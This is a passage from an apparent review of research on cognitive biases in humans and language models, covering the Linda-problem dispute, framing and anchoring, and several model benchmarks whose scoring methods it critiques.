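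No model passed more than 40% of the tasks in the benchmark of random values by Abaskohi and colleagues, with 100 draws per task. The threshold was lenient because a model failed a task only if a statistical test gave a probability below 1 in 10,000 that such a mismatch would arise by chance. GPT-5.4 passed 15%, while the far smaller Qwen-3.5-2B passed 18%. In these tests, the models answered without reasoning first. Letting them reason raised some scores but did not solve the problem.

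Psychologists have long reported that people, too, cannot produce random sequences on request, although Lopes argued in 1982 that this research relied on too narrow an idea of randomness. Abaskohi and colleagues cite studies in which models' random numbers showed human-like biases, and one in which models did better before they were trained to be assistants than after. They also cite work on games in which the best strategy is to choose at random with certain probabilities. Models could state the right probabilities but did not follow them when making their own choices.

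### The dispute over Linda

In 1996 Kahneman and Tversky argued with Gigerenzer in the journal *Psychological Review* about whether people who choose the feminist bank teller have made a mistake.

The argument was partly about what a probability is. Frequentist statisticians define it as how often something happens over many repetitions, so for them the probability that one particular woman is a bank teller is meaningless. Gigerenzer objected to psychologists imposing the opposite view on their participants and then calling disagreement an illusion. Kahneman and Tversky called this "normative agnosticism" and said it would excuse someone who gave a probability of 0.99 both to an event and to its opposite. They added that the conjunction rule is essentially a matter of logic. *Gigerenzer's normative critique of Kahneman and Tversky* attributes a milder position to Gigerenzer, that norms for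 single cases may exist but researchers have assumed them without argument.

The other part was about language and is more directly relevant to language models. Gigerenzer called the conjunction rule a "content-blind" norm, because a participant could satisfy it without reading the description of Linda. In ordinary English, "probable" can also mean plausible, or reasonable to expect given the evidence. About 20 to 50% of participants seem to take "Linda is a bank teller" to mean that she is not a feminist, and 10 to 20% seem to read the combined statement as "if Linda is a bank teller, then she is active in the feminist movement". Under any of these readings, the usual answer does not break any rule of probability.

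Hertwig and Gigerenzer (1999), in *The 'Conjunction Fallacy' Revisited*, tested how 18 students in Munich understood the word "probable". Fifteen of them broke the conjunction rule. The students then explained the word to an imaginary participant who spoke little German. Only 7 of their 39 paraphrases were mathematical, and 12 of the 15 students who broke the rule gave none. Hertwig and Gigerenzer explain this with the philosopher Paul Grice's principle that listeners expect what they hear in conversation to be relevant. The description of Linda would be irrelevant to a purely mathematical question, so people infer that the question is about something else. The evidence is suggestive, but the sample was small, and the students gave their paraphrases after answering, so they may have been justifying their answers.

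These readings seem to explain only part of the effect, since most students still chose the combination when Tversky and Kahneman reworded the bank-teller option or asked for a bet.

Both sides agreed that people do much better when they estimate frequencies. In a question about a health survey, 65% of participants broke the conjunction rule when estimating percentages, but only 25% did when estimating how many of 100 men had had heart attacks. Kahneman and Tversky held that counting people makes it obvious that one group contains the other. If so, the error should return when each person sees only one of the two questions. They asked separate groups of Stanford students how many of 1,000 women like Linda fit one of the descriptions. The median answer was in the "13–20" category for bank tellers and in the "more than 50" category for "bank tellers and active feminists".

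Hertwig replied that "bank tellers and active feminists" can mean everyone in either group, just as "we invited friends and colleagues" does. Changing "and" to "who are" made the difference disappear. Kahneman and Hertwig then designed three experiments together, with Barbara Mellers as the arbiter. *Do Frequency Representations Eliminate Conjunction Effects?* (Mellers, Hertwig and Kahneman, 2001) reports these average estimates of how many of 100 women like Linda fit each description. Each participant saw only one description.

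| Description | With one unrelated category | With no other category | With five other categories, ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bank tellers | 24.6 | 21.4 | 14.3 |
| Bank tellers "and" feminists | 39.9 | 30.4 | 26.4 |
| Bank tellers "and are" feminists | 40.2 | 21.8 | 22.8 |
| Bank tellers "who are" feminists | 34.6 | 23.1 | – |

In the first experiment, every phrase in the table produced the error, even "who are", which both Kahneman and Hertwig had expected to remove it. Without the unrelated category, only the ambiguous "and" produced the error, as Hertwig had predicted. With five other categories, "and are" produced it again as well. Kahneman and Hertwig still disagreed about the explanation. Because a few irrelevant options can create or remove the human effect, people and models need to see exactly the same list when a model is tested.

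### Rationality as success in an environment

Gigerenzer's objections reflect a different idea of what a norm should be. *Ecological rationality* judges a decision method by how well it works in the environment where people use it, not by whether its answers obey a fixed rule. For example, someone guessing which of two cities is larger could rely on the single most informative clue and ignore the rest. This breaks the rule that a rational person uses all the available information, yet on many real data sets it predicts about as well as statistical methods that use every clue, and sometimes better.

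*Cognitive Illusion Controversy* recommends testing people under conditions like those in which they normally reason. *When and why framing effects are neither errors nor mistakes* defines an error as a breach of a rational norm in the laboratory and a mistake as something that does harm in ordinary life. It argues that errors need not lead to mistakes.

Gigerenzer and colleagues argued that people seem overconfident on general knowledge quizzes because quiz setters pick misleading questions, and that the effect should disappear if the questions are a random sample. It did disappear in some experiments that used randomly chosen pairs of cities. But Kahneman and Tversky cite other experiments, also with randomly chosen but slightly harder questions, in which people remained substantially overconfident. So the choice of questions can exaggerate the bias but does not account for all of it.

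### Frames and anchors that carry information

Even invariance, which looks like the safest norm, can be disputed, because a speaker's choice between two descriptions of the same facts can be informative. Sher and McKenzie (2006), in *Information Leakage from Logically Equivalent Frames*, argue that a framing effect is irrational only if the frames are "information equivalent", meaning that listeners can infer nothing relevant from the speaker's choice between them. In an example from Holmes, Wu and colleagues (2026), labelling ground beef "75% lean" may suggest that beef is usually less lean than this, while "25% fat" may suggest that it is usually less fatty.

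To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose surgeons mention the 90% survival rate for 70% of the operations they favour and 40% of those they doubt, and otherwise mention the 10% death rate. A patient who initially thinks the surgeon is equally likely to favour or doubt the operation should put the chance that the surgeon favours it at 64% after hearing the survival rate, or 33% after hearing the death rate. A patient who trusts the surgeon's judgment would therefore be right to let the wording influence their decision.

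The argument about the disease problem is instead about how people read its numbers. According to Data Colada, a blog about research methods, David Mandel argues that people read "200 people will be saved" as "at least 200" and "400 people will die" as "at least 400". On that reading, the certain programme is better in the first version than in the second, so it makes sense to prefer it only in the first. In a later experiment, Mandel found the framing effect among participants who read the numbers as minimums but not among those who read them as exact. Fisher (2020), in *Rationalising Framing Effects*, questions whether the effect would be rational even if people do read the numbers as minimums.

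Anchors raise a similar problem. A number in an experimenter's question, unlike one from a wheel of fortune, might be there because the experimenter thinks it plausible. Under the norm, some movement towards it is then correct. Suppose a person's own estimate is 25 with a typical error of 10, and a source whose typical error is 20 gives 45. If the errors are independent, the best combined estimate weights each number by one over the square of its typical error, which puts it a fifth of the way from 25 to 45, at 29. Moving as far as 35 would still be a bias. If an experiment does not specify where the number came from, researchers cannot tell how much movement is too much.

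### Asking who gives the textbook answer

If researchers can always find a reading that makes an answer sensible, no answer will count as an error. In 2000 the psychologists Keith Stanovich and Richard West complained that critics of this research question a norm only when most people violate it. They proposed an independent check. If a norm is right for a task, people who think harder or more capably should be more likely to follow it.

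In a study of 150 students, the 121 who broke the conjunction rule on the Linda problem had scored an average of 82 points lower on the SAT, the American college admissions test, than the 29 who followed it, a difference of about 0.75 standard deviations. On the disease problem, where each student saw both versions, most chose consistently, and those students had higher cognitive ability than those who switched. Other researchers had found that framing effects shrink when people have to take more time or justify their choice.

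The check gave evidence against the standard norm in the cab problem. Students who trusted the witness had higher cognitive ability than those who gave answers near 41%, and a similar problem about a medical test showed the same pattern. Stanovich and West's results therefore support Tversky and Kahneman on the Linda and disease problems but leave the norm for the cab problem in doubt. Even the Linda result has another possible explanation, because students who do well on admissions tests may also be good at guessing what a test setter means.

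### What this means for scoring a model

Gigerenzer wrote in 1996 that no computer program had yet mastered the human skill of working out from context what a word like "probable" means. Language models learn from text that mostly uses such words in their everyday sense, so a model that chooses the feminist bank teller may have interpreted the question as many people do. A low error rate is also ambiguous. When GPT-5 broke the conjunction rule less often than people did in the study by Imannezhad and colleagues, it may have been better at probability, or it may have interpreted "probable" in the textbook sense more often.

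Researchers can test whether a model misunderstood the question with the methods psychologists used on people. They can ask the model to paraphrase the question. They can also reword it by replacing "probable" with a bet or a frequency, writing "exactly 200 people", or specifying that an anchor came from a random generator. If the error persists after all the relevant changes, a misunderstanding is unlikely to explain it. Hertwig has since turned to models in a conference tutorial, *Cognitive Effects and Biases in Large Language Models* (Schedl, Hertwig and colleagues, 2026), which compares the assumptions that psychologists and computer scientists bring to such tests.

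A model that satisfies the norm may still give poor advice. One that always recommended the 50% chance of $1,000 would score perfectly as a payoff maximiser but would serve someone who needs $400 for the rent badly. A model that ignored the wording of a surgeon's letter would pass a test of invariance but might miss a hint about the surgeon's opinion. The wording carries no such hint when a program produces both versions of a test question, but the prompt may not indicate this.

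When a model stands in for human participants, whether its answers change when people's do matters more than who is right about Linda. A model that rated feminist bank tellers as more numerous than bank tellers under every condition in Mellers and colleagues' table would reproduce the famous result, but would wrongly predict people's answers when the unrelated category is removed.

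## Classic psychology questions put to models

The simplest way to look for human biases in a model is to ask it questions copied from psychology papers and classify its answers. Researchers don't need to recruit participants, because they take the typical human answer from published experiments.

Binz and Schulz gave GPT-3 classic psychology tasks on decision-making, information search, deliberation and causal reasoning. *(Ir)rationality and Cognitive Biases in Large Language Models* (Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi, 2024) summarises their results: GPT-3 did as well as people or better, but small changes to the wording could make it do far worse, probably because its training data included the original questions.

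*Human-like intuitive behavior and reasoning biases emerged in large language models* (Hagendorff, Fabi and Kosinski, 2023) compared successive OpenAI models on semantic illusions and the Cognitive Reflection Test. Semantic illusions are questions with a false detail that people tend to overlook, such as how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark. Each question in the Cognitive Reflection Test has a tempting wrong answer. In one such question, a patch of lily pads doubles in size every day and covers a lake in 48 days. Many people say it covered half the lake after 24 days, but the answer is 47.

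Hagendorff and colleagues sorted the answers into correct, intuitive (the tempting error) and atypical (any other error). Small models gave mostly atypical answers, larger ones gave mostly intuitive answers, and ChatGPT and GPT-4 gave mostly correct ones. ChatGPT and GPT-4 could write out their reasoning before answering, but they stayed accurate when the researchers prevented this. A small model that gives an atypical answer such as "3 days" avoids the human error only because it has failed to interpret the question, so the human error first appeared as the models improved.

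GPT-3 showed some human cognitive effects but not others. In *Cognitive Effects in Large Language Models*, Shaki, Kraus and Wooldridge (2023) tested a late version of the model for effects that psychologists usually detect from reaction times. They measured the probability that the model gave to the right answer instead of its speed. In one test, they asked GPT-3 whether four spaced-out letters could form a word. Its average confidence was 0.76 after a related word and 0.56 after an unrelated one, much as people recognise a word faster after a related one. The effect disappeared when the first word was not part of a sentence or question. They found no anchoring, although an earlier study had reported it in GPT-3.

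### Wrong answers that people do not give

Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi gave twelve tasks to seven models released by 2023. Most of the tasks, including the Linda problem, came from Kahneman and Tversky. Another was the Wason selection task, in which a person sees four cards, such as E, K, 4 and 7, and must choose which to turn over to test the rule that a card with a vowel on one side has an even number on the other. The right answer is E and 7, but people often choose E and 4. Three of the twelve tasks were rewordings that make a problem easier for people. The models' answers varied, so each model got each task ten times.

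The scoring had two dimensions: whether the final answer was correct, and whether it was human-like. A correct answer counted as human-like if the reasoning behind it was sound, and as not human-like if the reasoning was faulty. A wrong answer counted as human-like if it showed the bias that the task was meant to reveal. All other wrong answers were not human-like, including those that followed from correct reasoning. The published percentages correspond to these numbers of answers, out of 120 for each model:

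| Model | Correct, sound reasoning | Correct, faulty reasoning | Human error | Other error | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 83 | 14 | 5 | 18 | 0 |
| Claude 2 (Anthropic) | 66 | 12 | 15 | 26 | 1 |
| Bard (Google) | 43 | 28 | 10 | 39 | 0 |
| GPT-3.5 | 35 | 5 | 26 | 53 | 1 |
| Llama 2 70B (Meta) | 18 | 6 | 0 | 46 | 50 |
| Llama 2 13B (Meta) | 6 | 23 | 4 | 84 | 3 |
| Llama 2 7B (Meta) | 3 | 23 | 20 | 73 | 1 |

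Of the 419 wrong answers, only 80 (19%) were the typical human error. Many of the others made no sense. On a version of the Wason task, Bard's explanation correctly included two items to turn over, but its final answer included only one. The same model could also solve a task on one attempt and fail it on the next.

Whether an error counted as human-like was partly a matter of judgment. In the Monty Hall problem, a contestant picks one of three doors, the host opens another to reveal a goat, and the contestant may switch to the remaining door. Switching doubles the chance of winning the car. Llama 2 7B wrote that staying would lose and switching would win, and concluded from this that the choice did not matter. Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi scored this answer as not human-like. But many people also say the choice does not matter, because they think two closed doors must have equal chances,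 so a scorer who looked only at the conclusion could have called it the human error.

The label "human-like" is misleading for correct answers, because these tasks are famous for people getting them wrong. GPT-4 was rated the most human-like model, with 88 of its 120 answers in the two human-like classes, mainly because it was right so often. The comparison also doesn't report how many of people's errors differ from the textbook one. Without that, the 19% figure shows that the models rarely made the famous mistakes, but not how far their errors as a whole differed from people's.

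*Rationality Check! Benchmarking the Rationality of Large Language Models* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2025) presents a larger benchmark that drops the second dimension and scores only rationality. It collects tests and questionnaires from several fields and takes the human scores from earlier studies. On the abstract version of the Wason task, people scored 0.19 out of 1, GPT-4o scored 0.33, and OpenAI's reasoning model o1 scored 1. On the Cognitive Reflection Test, people scored 0.21 and all six models in the same comparison scored 1. Changing the names and numbers in three of the tests barely altered most models' scores, which is some evidence that the models weren't relying on memorised answers.

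Over 17 measures from cognitive science, o1 averaged 0.77 and people averaged 0.58, but the gap varied widely between measures. On the illusion of control, the tendency to overestimate one's influence over events, people scored 0.59 and o1 scored 0. Reasoning did not always improve the average. The reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 averaged 0.75, while its ordinary counterpart, DeepSeek-V3, averaged 0.79. Some of the measures are questionnaires on which a model rates how much it likes careful thought, so they do not test whether it thinks carefully. A poor score also does not show whether the model made the human mistake or a different one.

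### Biases in beliefs and biases in preferences

In *Behavioral Economics of AI*, Bini, Cong and colleagues (2025) asked whether models handle beliefs and preferences differently. A bias in beliefs is an error about what is true or likely, such as the conjunction fallacy. A bias in preferences is an inconsistency in what someone chooses. They judged beliefs against probability theory and preferences against expected utility theory.

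Bini and colleagues put ten questions about beliefs and six about preferences to twelve models from four families. They tested a large recent model, a smaller recent one and an older one from each family. The large recent models were GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3 70B, released in 2023 and 2024. They asked each model each question 100 times at temperature 0.5, and classified the answers as rational, human-like (irrational in the way most common among people) or neither.

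One preference question has two versions. In the first, a person receives $1,000 and then chooses between another $500 for certain and a 50% chance of another $1,000. In the second, the person receives $2,000 and then chooses between losing $500 for certain and a 50% chance of losing $1,000. Both versions offer the same final sums, either $1,500 for certain or an even chance of $1,000 or $2,000. Most people take the certain option in the first version and gamble in the second, so this pair of choices is the human-like answer. An answer counts as rational only if it takes the certain option both times.

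The table gives the results for the six preference questions. The first number in each cell is the percentage of rational answers, and the second is the percentage of human-like ones. The remaining answers were neither.

| Human-like pattern | GPT-4 | Claude 3 Opus | Gemini 1.5 Pro | Llama 3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Avoids risk with gains but gambles with losses | 0 / 100 | 0 / 100 | 0 / 100 | 100 / 0 |
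| Refuses an even bet to win $110 or lose $100 | 100 / 0 | 34 / 66 | 12 / 88 | 100 / 0 |
| Gambles on a tiny chance of a large gain but pays to avoid a tiny chance of a large loss | 92 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 28 / 0 |
| Drives five minutes to save $5 on a $15 calculator but not on a $125 one | 19 / 81 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 100 | 0 / 100 |
| Bets on an urn with known contents over an unknown one, whichever colour wins | 0 / 100 | 0 / 100 | 0 / 100 | 0 / 100 |
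| Takes $100 today over $110 tomorrow, but would wait the extra day a month from now | 100 / 0 | 0 / 100 | 0 / 100 | 7 / 93 |

Gemini 1.5 Pro gave mostly rational answers to all ten belief questions, GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus to eight each, and Llama 3 70B to five. All four solved the Linda problem on every attempt. Smaller and older models did worse. Gemini 1.5 Flash gave mostly rational answers to five belief questions, and Gemini 1.0 Pro to two.

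Bini and colleagues compared the older models with the large recent ones across all four families. The large recent models' share of rational answers was 41 percentage points higher on the belief questions but 23 points lower on the preference questions, where their share of human-like answers was 27 points higher. Bini and colleagues also compared smaller recent models with larger ones. The larger models' share of rational answers was 24 points higher for beliefs and 33 points lower for preferences. Their share of human-like preference answers was 22 points higher, but this difference was not statistically significant.

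In comparing models by size, Bini and colleagues also treated GPT-4o as the smaller version of GPT-4, but OpenAI has not published the size of either. GPT-4o was newer, too, and scored higher on a standard test of knowledge. The significance tests are also unreliable, because the usual method of adjusting for similarity among answers to the same question works poorly with only six questions.

### How much sixteen questions can tell

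Asking a model the same question a hundred times measures precisely how it responds to that question, but may reveal little about the underlying bias. Bini and colleagues used three questions to test for neglect of sample size, and the same model could pass one and fail another. GPT-4 answered two of them correctly every time. In the third, it had to guess the majority colour in an urn, and could draw either 9 beads from a small urn or 15 from a large one, replacing each bead before the next draw. More draws give more information, but GPT-4 chose the small urn on all 100 attempts. Llama 3 70B got this question right every time but failed one of the others every time. They tested most of the other biases with only one question each, so a different question might have changed the result.

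Some of the questions were also easier than the originals. The test for the gambler's fallacy, the belief that a run of heads makes tails more likely, includes only one head and describes the coin as unbiased. The anchoring prompt includes both numbers from the wheel of fortune, while each person in the original experiment saw only one, so a model can notice the comparison and give the same estimate twice. For the calculator question, Bini and colleagues cut the drive from 20 minutes to five to allow for inflation since 1981, so the human answers they relied on were to a slightly different question.

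Only the majority's answer counts as human-like, but some people answer differently. A model that gave each answer as often as people do would therefore score below 100%, so a score of 100% usually means that the model has exaggerated the human pattern.

Bini and colleagues classed a model as mainly rational or mainly human-like by testing whether more than 50% of its answers were of that type. With 100 answers, at least 59 must be of one type to pass this test at the 5% level. This threshold is the same for every question, but the share expected from guessing varies. Guessing would give the human-like answer half the time on the Linda question, which has two options, but only 25% of the time on the question about gains and losses, where one of the four possible pairs of choices is human-like. A model that gave that pair 45% of the time would be well above chance but would fail the test.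 Comparing the model's share with the share among people would be more informative.

Another weakness is that the options in three of the six preference questions have the same expected payoff. A 50% chance of $1,000 is worth $500 on average, and a one-in-a-thousand chance of $5,000 is worth $5. In each case, the alternative is that same amount for certain. In the urn question, someone with no information about the unknown urn has no reason to think either colour is more likely, so both urns offer an even chance. A person who cares only about the average payoff would be indifferent in all three cases and could give the human-like answers without being inconsistent. Making one option worth slightly more would show whether the model has a real preference or is just breaking a tie.

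### Forecasts, investments and instructions

Bini and colleagues also repeated two experiments that are closer to financial decisions, using the six models that could read charts. In the first, a model saw 40 past values of a series and forecast the next ones. The series followed the rule

x_t = μ + ρ x_{t−1} + ε_t

where μ is a constant, ε_t is a random shock, and ρ is the persistence, the share of one value that carries over to the next. If μ is 0 and ρ is 0.2, the best forecast after a value of 50 is 10. Someone who takes ρ to be 0.6 would forecast 30. People tend to overestimate persistence, most of all when it is low.

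The one-step-ahead forecasts of GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Gemini 1.5 Pro implied nearly the correct persistence, while those of GPT-4o, Claude 3 Haiku and Gemini 1.5 Flash implied too much, as people's do. This fits the pattern for beliefs. But the three large models were rational in only this version of the task. They made the human error when they forecast five steps ahead, and also one step ahead when the prompt gave them the rule, even though knowing the rule does not change people's forecasts.

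In the second experiment, the models looked at price charts of 1,000 stocks and decided how much to invest in each. People invest more when the most eye-catching parts of a chart show good returns. Bini and colleagues concluded that larger models were more human-like because these returns had a more positive effect on their investments than on smaller models' investments. But when the estimates on their main measure are added up, the effect is clearly positive only for Claude 3 Opus (0.017). It is slightly negative for GPT-4 (−0.002) and Gemini 1.5 Pro (−0.008), so these two were closer to the human pattern than the smaller models were but did not match it.

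Telling the models to be rational helped only a little. Adding one sentence that asked them to think of themselves as a rational investor who uses expected utility raised rational answers by 4.3 percentage points on the preference questions and 3.3 points on the belief questions, though the increase on the belief questions was only marginally significant. Asking them to act as an ordinary retail investor lowered rational answers by 3.9 points on the preference questions and made no clear difference on the belief questions.

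On three of the preference questions, Bini and colleagues expanded the rational-investor sentence. Adding a four-step procedure for calculating expected utility did not help. Adding a summary of Kahneman and Tversky's findings, with an instruction to avoid the mistakes it described, reduced rational answers by 29 points. They suspect information overload. The result also fits the argument in *Mimicry without understanding* that models copy the biases they read about.

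They suggest two possible causes of the main pattern. Developers train models on human ratings of their answers (reinforcement learning from human feedback), which may pass on human preferences. More training data and computing power may also help models answer questions about beliefs correctly. The experiment doesn't directly support either conjecture, because all twelve models, including the older ones, had been trained on human feedback. Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi cite a study by Itzhak and colleagues that comes closer to a test. It found that training on human feedback, and training to follow instructions, could create or strengthen biases, including belief bias, the tendency to judge an argument by whether its conclusion is believable. Belief bias is an error of reasoning, so human feedback may affect models' reasoning as well as their preferences.

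### Preferences in reasoning models

*Sparks of Rationality* (Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues, 2026) found that human preferences were mostly weak in reasoning models, although they should be strong if more capable models have more human preferences. The study used small open models, chiefly Alibaba's Qwen3-4B, which can answer with or without reasoning first. With reasoning, models were more consistent in tests of the axioms behind expected utility theory, such as the rule that someone who prefers A to B and B to C should prefer A to C. Qwen3-4B switched from a certain sum to a gamble almost exactly when the gamble became worth more on average. It also showed little loss aversion and treated probabilities nearly at face value.

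Three departures from this pattern remained. Qwen3-4B's answers required less extra money for longer waits than for shorter ones, which is hard to reconcile with any sensible attitude to time. The larger Qwen3-8B did not have this problem.

Most of the models also chose an urn with known contents over an unknown one almost every time. Tak and colleagues describe this as far stronger than the usual human tendency, whereas Bini and colleagues class the same behaviour as human-like. Both descriptions are accurate, since the models have the same preference as people but more strongly. But this preference may not be a bias. In Tak and colleagues' version, only red wins, so a model that assigned the unknown urn a lower chance of red would be right to avoid it. A model that treated the chances as equal would also give up no expected winnings by choosing the known urn, because both urns offered the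 same prize.

The third departure was a reversal of the endowment effect, which is people's tendency to ask more for an object they own than they would pay to acquire it. All the models that Tak and colleagues tested showed this reversal. For a set of everyday objects such as a mug and a notebook, Qwen3-4B's selling price averaged $5.17 and its buying price averaged $7.89. To test whether the model was interpreting selling as getting rid of something unwanted, Tak and colleagues changed the prompt so that the object was a gift and someone else wanted to buy it, but the selling price was still only $4.13.

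They suggest that training to be helpful makes models quote a fair price instead of holding out for more. The wording of the prompts may also contribute, because they asked for the minimum price the model would accept and the maximum it would pay. If the model estimated that a mug costs between $5 and $8, it might have given $5 as the minimum and $8 as the maximum. The gift version also asked for a minimum, so it does not rule out this explanation.

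## Large benchmarks built from paired prompts

To test each bias with more than one or two questions, researchers write a template for it, and a program or another language model fills in the details hundreds of times. Many benchmarks use *paired prompts*, two versions of a question that differ only in a feature that should not matter under the norm.

### From two answers to one score

Malberg, Poletukhin and colleagues (2024), in *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs*, built a collection of 30,000 such tests, which several later studies have reused. In one of the anchoring tests, the model plays a marketing manager deciding what share of a budget to spend on promoting a new phone package on social media. The control version only asks what share the manager chooses. The treatment version first asks, "Do you intend to allocate more than 87% for this purpose?" Both versions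 offer the same eleven options, from 0% to 100% in steps of ten. A program picked the number 87, so it should not change the model's answer.

Because the options are in order, a researcher can measure how far the answer moves and in which direction. *The Long Road to the Same Answer*, an October 2026 study by Obada Kraishan that reuses 30 of these items, gives each one the score

s = k × (μ_T − μ_C) / (n − 1)

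Here μ_C and μ_T are the average option numbers the model chose in the control and treatment versions, and n is the number of options. The direction k is +1 if the bias would push people towards higher-numbered options in the treatment version, and −1 if it would push them towards lower ones. A positive score therefore means the model's choices shifted in the same direction as the human bias, and a negative score means they shifted in the opposite direction. Dividing by n − 1 keeps every score between −1 and 1.

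Suppose a model answers each version of the budget question ten times. Its choices average option 5.2 (an allocation of 42%) in the control version and option 6.8 (58%) in the treatment version. The anchor of 87% would pull people upwards, so k is +1 and s = (6.8 − 5.2) / 10 = 0.16. With an anchor of 10%, k would be −1 and the same upward shift would give s = −0.16.

Malberg and colleagues use a different formula. They take one answer to each version at temperature 0, and in its simplest form their score is

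m = k × (a_C − a_T) / max(a_C, a_T)

where a_C and a_T are the two answers. A move of one step scores 0.33 between options 2 and 3 but only 0.10 between options 9 and 10, whereas Kraishan's formula treats the two moves alike. The subtraction also runs the other way round, so anyone who takes k from one formula and puts it into the other has to flip its sign.

### Thirty biases in twenty models

Malberg and colleagues wrote a pair of templates for each of 30 biases. GPT-4o then produced 200 management scenarios and filled in the templates, making five tests for each combination of bias and scenario, or 30,000 in total. The researchers checked 300 by hand and found three with flaws that might affect the result. They gave all the tests to 2024 versions of 20 models, including GPT-4o, and let the models reason in writing before choosing an answer.

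Most of the 30 biases had a positive average score. Framing averaged 0.41, anchoring 0.39 and loss aversion 0.33. The highest average, 0.54, was for information bias, the habit of asking for more information when it could not change the decision. Scores differed widely between models. On loss aversion, for example, GPT-4o scored 0.62 and Gemini 1.5 Pro scored 0.01.

Two biases had strongly negative averages. People tend to stick with the status quo, but the models preferred the alternative. Investors tend to sell assets that have gained value and keep those that have lost value (the disposition effect), but the models preferred to sell the losing asset.

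### What random answering would score

Malberg and colleagues also scored a program that chose its answers at random. Its average score was about zero because shifts in the human direction and against it cancel out. But when they averaged the scores without their signs, the random program got 0.54 and the 20 models got between 0.32 and 0.41, so by this measure a program with no biases appeared more biased than every model.

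Like frame consistency, an unsigned average counts chance differences as bias. This makes it a poor basis for ranking models, although Malberg and colleagues use it to compare them. A signed score near zero can also be misleading. The smallest model, Llama 3.2 1B, scored 0.10 on framing and 0.02 on loss aversion, but it failed to choose an option in 33% of all tests. It probably did not understand the questions well enough to show a bias.

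The same problem affects *Conditional Cognitive Biases in LLMs*, which reuses the items for nine of these biases. The eight models had unsigned averages between 0.34 and 0.44. When a neutral user message came before the question, the average rose by 0.02 to 0.09 in seven of the models. This rise could reflect stronger biases or only less consistent answers.

In *The Bias is in the Details*, Knipper, Knipper and colleagues (2025) counted biased answers instead of measuring shifts. Working with psychologists, they wrote 220 scenarios for eight biases. They then used a program to make 25 variants of each scenario and presented every variant at five levels of detail. They collected about 2.8 million answers from 45 models and classified each as biased, unbiased or unrelated. Averaged over the eight biases, the share of biased answers ranged from 17.8% for OpenAI's o4-mini to 57.3% for Qwen2.5-0.5B,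 a very small model from Alibaba.

Whether 57.3% is high depends on how often random guessing would give a biased answer. One question asks who is more likely to be a photographer: Benjamin, who is casually dressed, James, who is formally dressed, or either. Only "Benjamin" fits the stereotype, so guessing would give the biased answer 33% of the time. In another example, you walk into a room, people start laughing, and you have to say whether this is good, bad or neither. Both "good" and "bad" count as biased because the scene is ambiguous, so the rate from guessing is 67%. A model that gave biased answers half the time would be 17 points above chance on the first question and 17 points below on the second.

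Llama 3.2 1B gave biased answers to 79% of the questions about ambiguous situations. If all of those questions had the same three options as the laughing example, that would be only 12 percentage points above chance. The main score is 1 minus the share of biased answers, so an off-topic answer counts as much as an unbiased one.

Subtracting the chance rate would help, but it would not show what caused the biased answers. Gemma 2 9B picked Benjamin, who was option A, and gave his baggy shirt and tattoos as the reason. A model that tended to pick option A would have given the same answer. Repeating the question with the two men's clothes swapped would distinguish between these explanations, which is the advantage of paired prompts.

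### More reasoning without less bias

Psychologists often attribute biases to quick, intuitive thinking that slower deliberation can correct. If reasoning models worked the same way, they would become less biased as they wrote more before answering. Kraishan tested this with five items for each of six biases. The seven models came from four families: Claude Haiku 4.5 with and without reasoning, GPT-5.1, DeepSeek-R1 and its non-reasoning counterpart DeepSeek-V3, and the reasoning and non-reasoning versions of Qwen3. Kraishan gave the models each version of each item ten times at temperature 1, with limits of up to 8,192 tokens for the reasoning models. The study took 12,350 calls.

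The limits did little to control how much the models wrote. Claude wrote more as the limit rose, but averaged only 620 tokens at the highest setting. GPT-5.1 wrote about 117 tokens whenever reasoning was on, whatever the limit. DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 did not keep to the limits, and exceeded the 1,024-token limit in 79% and 52% of their answers respectively. Kraishan therefore analysed the number of tokens each model actually wrote.

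In all four families, the average size of the effects, ignoring their direction, was slightly larger with reasoning than without. The pooled difference was 0.031, with a 95% interval from −0.010 to 0.074, so it could easily be chance. The effects also did not reliably shrink in any model as it wrote more. With ten draws of each version, random answering would produce an average size of about 0.11. The DeepSeek, OpenAI and Qwen models averaged between 0.24 and 0.30, more than noise alone would explain.

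The result covers only fairly short reasoning. Claude, the only model that reasoned at substantially greater length as the limit rose, averaged no more than about 800 tokens on any item, and no model averaged more than about 3,400. In other experiments, such as Ge and colleagues' study of gambles, reasoning models look much more rational.

The table shows the average signed score for each bias. The last column gives the probability of getting an average at least this far from zero if there were no effect, adjusted for the number of tests.

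| Bias | Average score | 95% interval | Adjusted p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anchoring | +0.163 | 0.111 to 0.215 | 0.037 |
| Availability (judging events likelier when examples come to mind easily) | −0.035 | −0.068 to 0.005 | 0.256 |
| Escalation of commitment (persisting with a failing decision) | −0.070 | −0.119 to −0.031 | 0.197 |
| Confirmation bias (discounting evidence against a past judgment) | −0.139 | −0.249 to −0.043 | 0.227 |
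| Framing | −0.336 | −0.403 to −0.245 | 0.010 |
| Loss aversion | −0.586 | −0.914 to 0.031 | 0.256 |

Only anchoring shifted answers in the same direction as in humans, and it did so in every model. On the eleven-option budget question, a score of 0.163 would be a shift of about 16 percentage points. Escalation, confirmation bias, framing and loss aversion shifted answers in the opposite direction in all seven models, but of these four, only framing passed the significance test.

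With five items per bias, the test has little statistical power. All seven models answered the same five items, so their agreement shows that those items have a consistent effect, but not that other items about the same bias would have one. Loss aversion had by far the largest average, but results varied so much across its five items that the interval includes zero.

Kraishan also tried telling the models to restate every number in the prompt before answering. Anchoring fell on all five items, but only by 0.015 on average, and the reduction was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.057).

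Knipper and colleagues had found that reasoning models were less affected by framing than other models of the same size. The reasoning model QwQ-32B gave the biased answer to 18% of their framing questions, compared with 40% for Qwen2.5-32B. This need not contradict Kraishan's result, because the tasks are different. Knipper and colleagues give the example of choosing between a surgeon with an 11% mortality rate and one with an 83% success rate. A model will get this right if it calculates that the first surgeon's success rate is 89%. In Kraishan's framing items, the model rates something described by a single percentage, stated positively in one version and negatively in the other. This requires no arithmetic, and the only error is to rate the two versions differently.

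### Are the reversed biases real?

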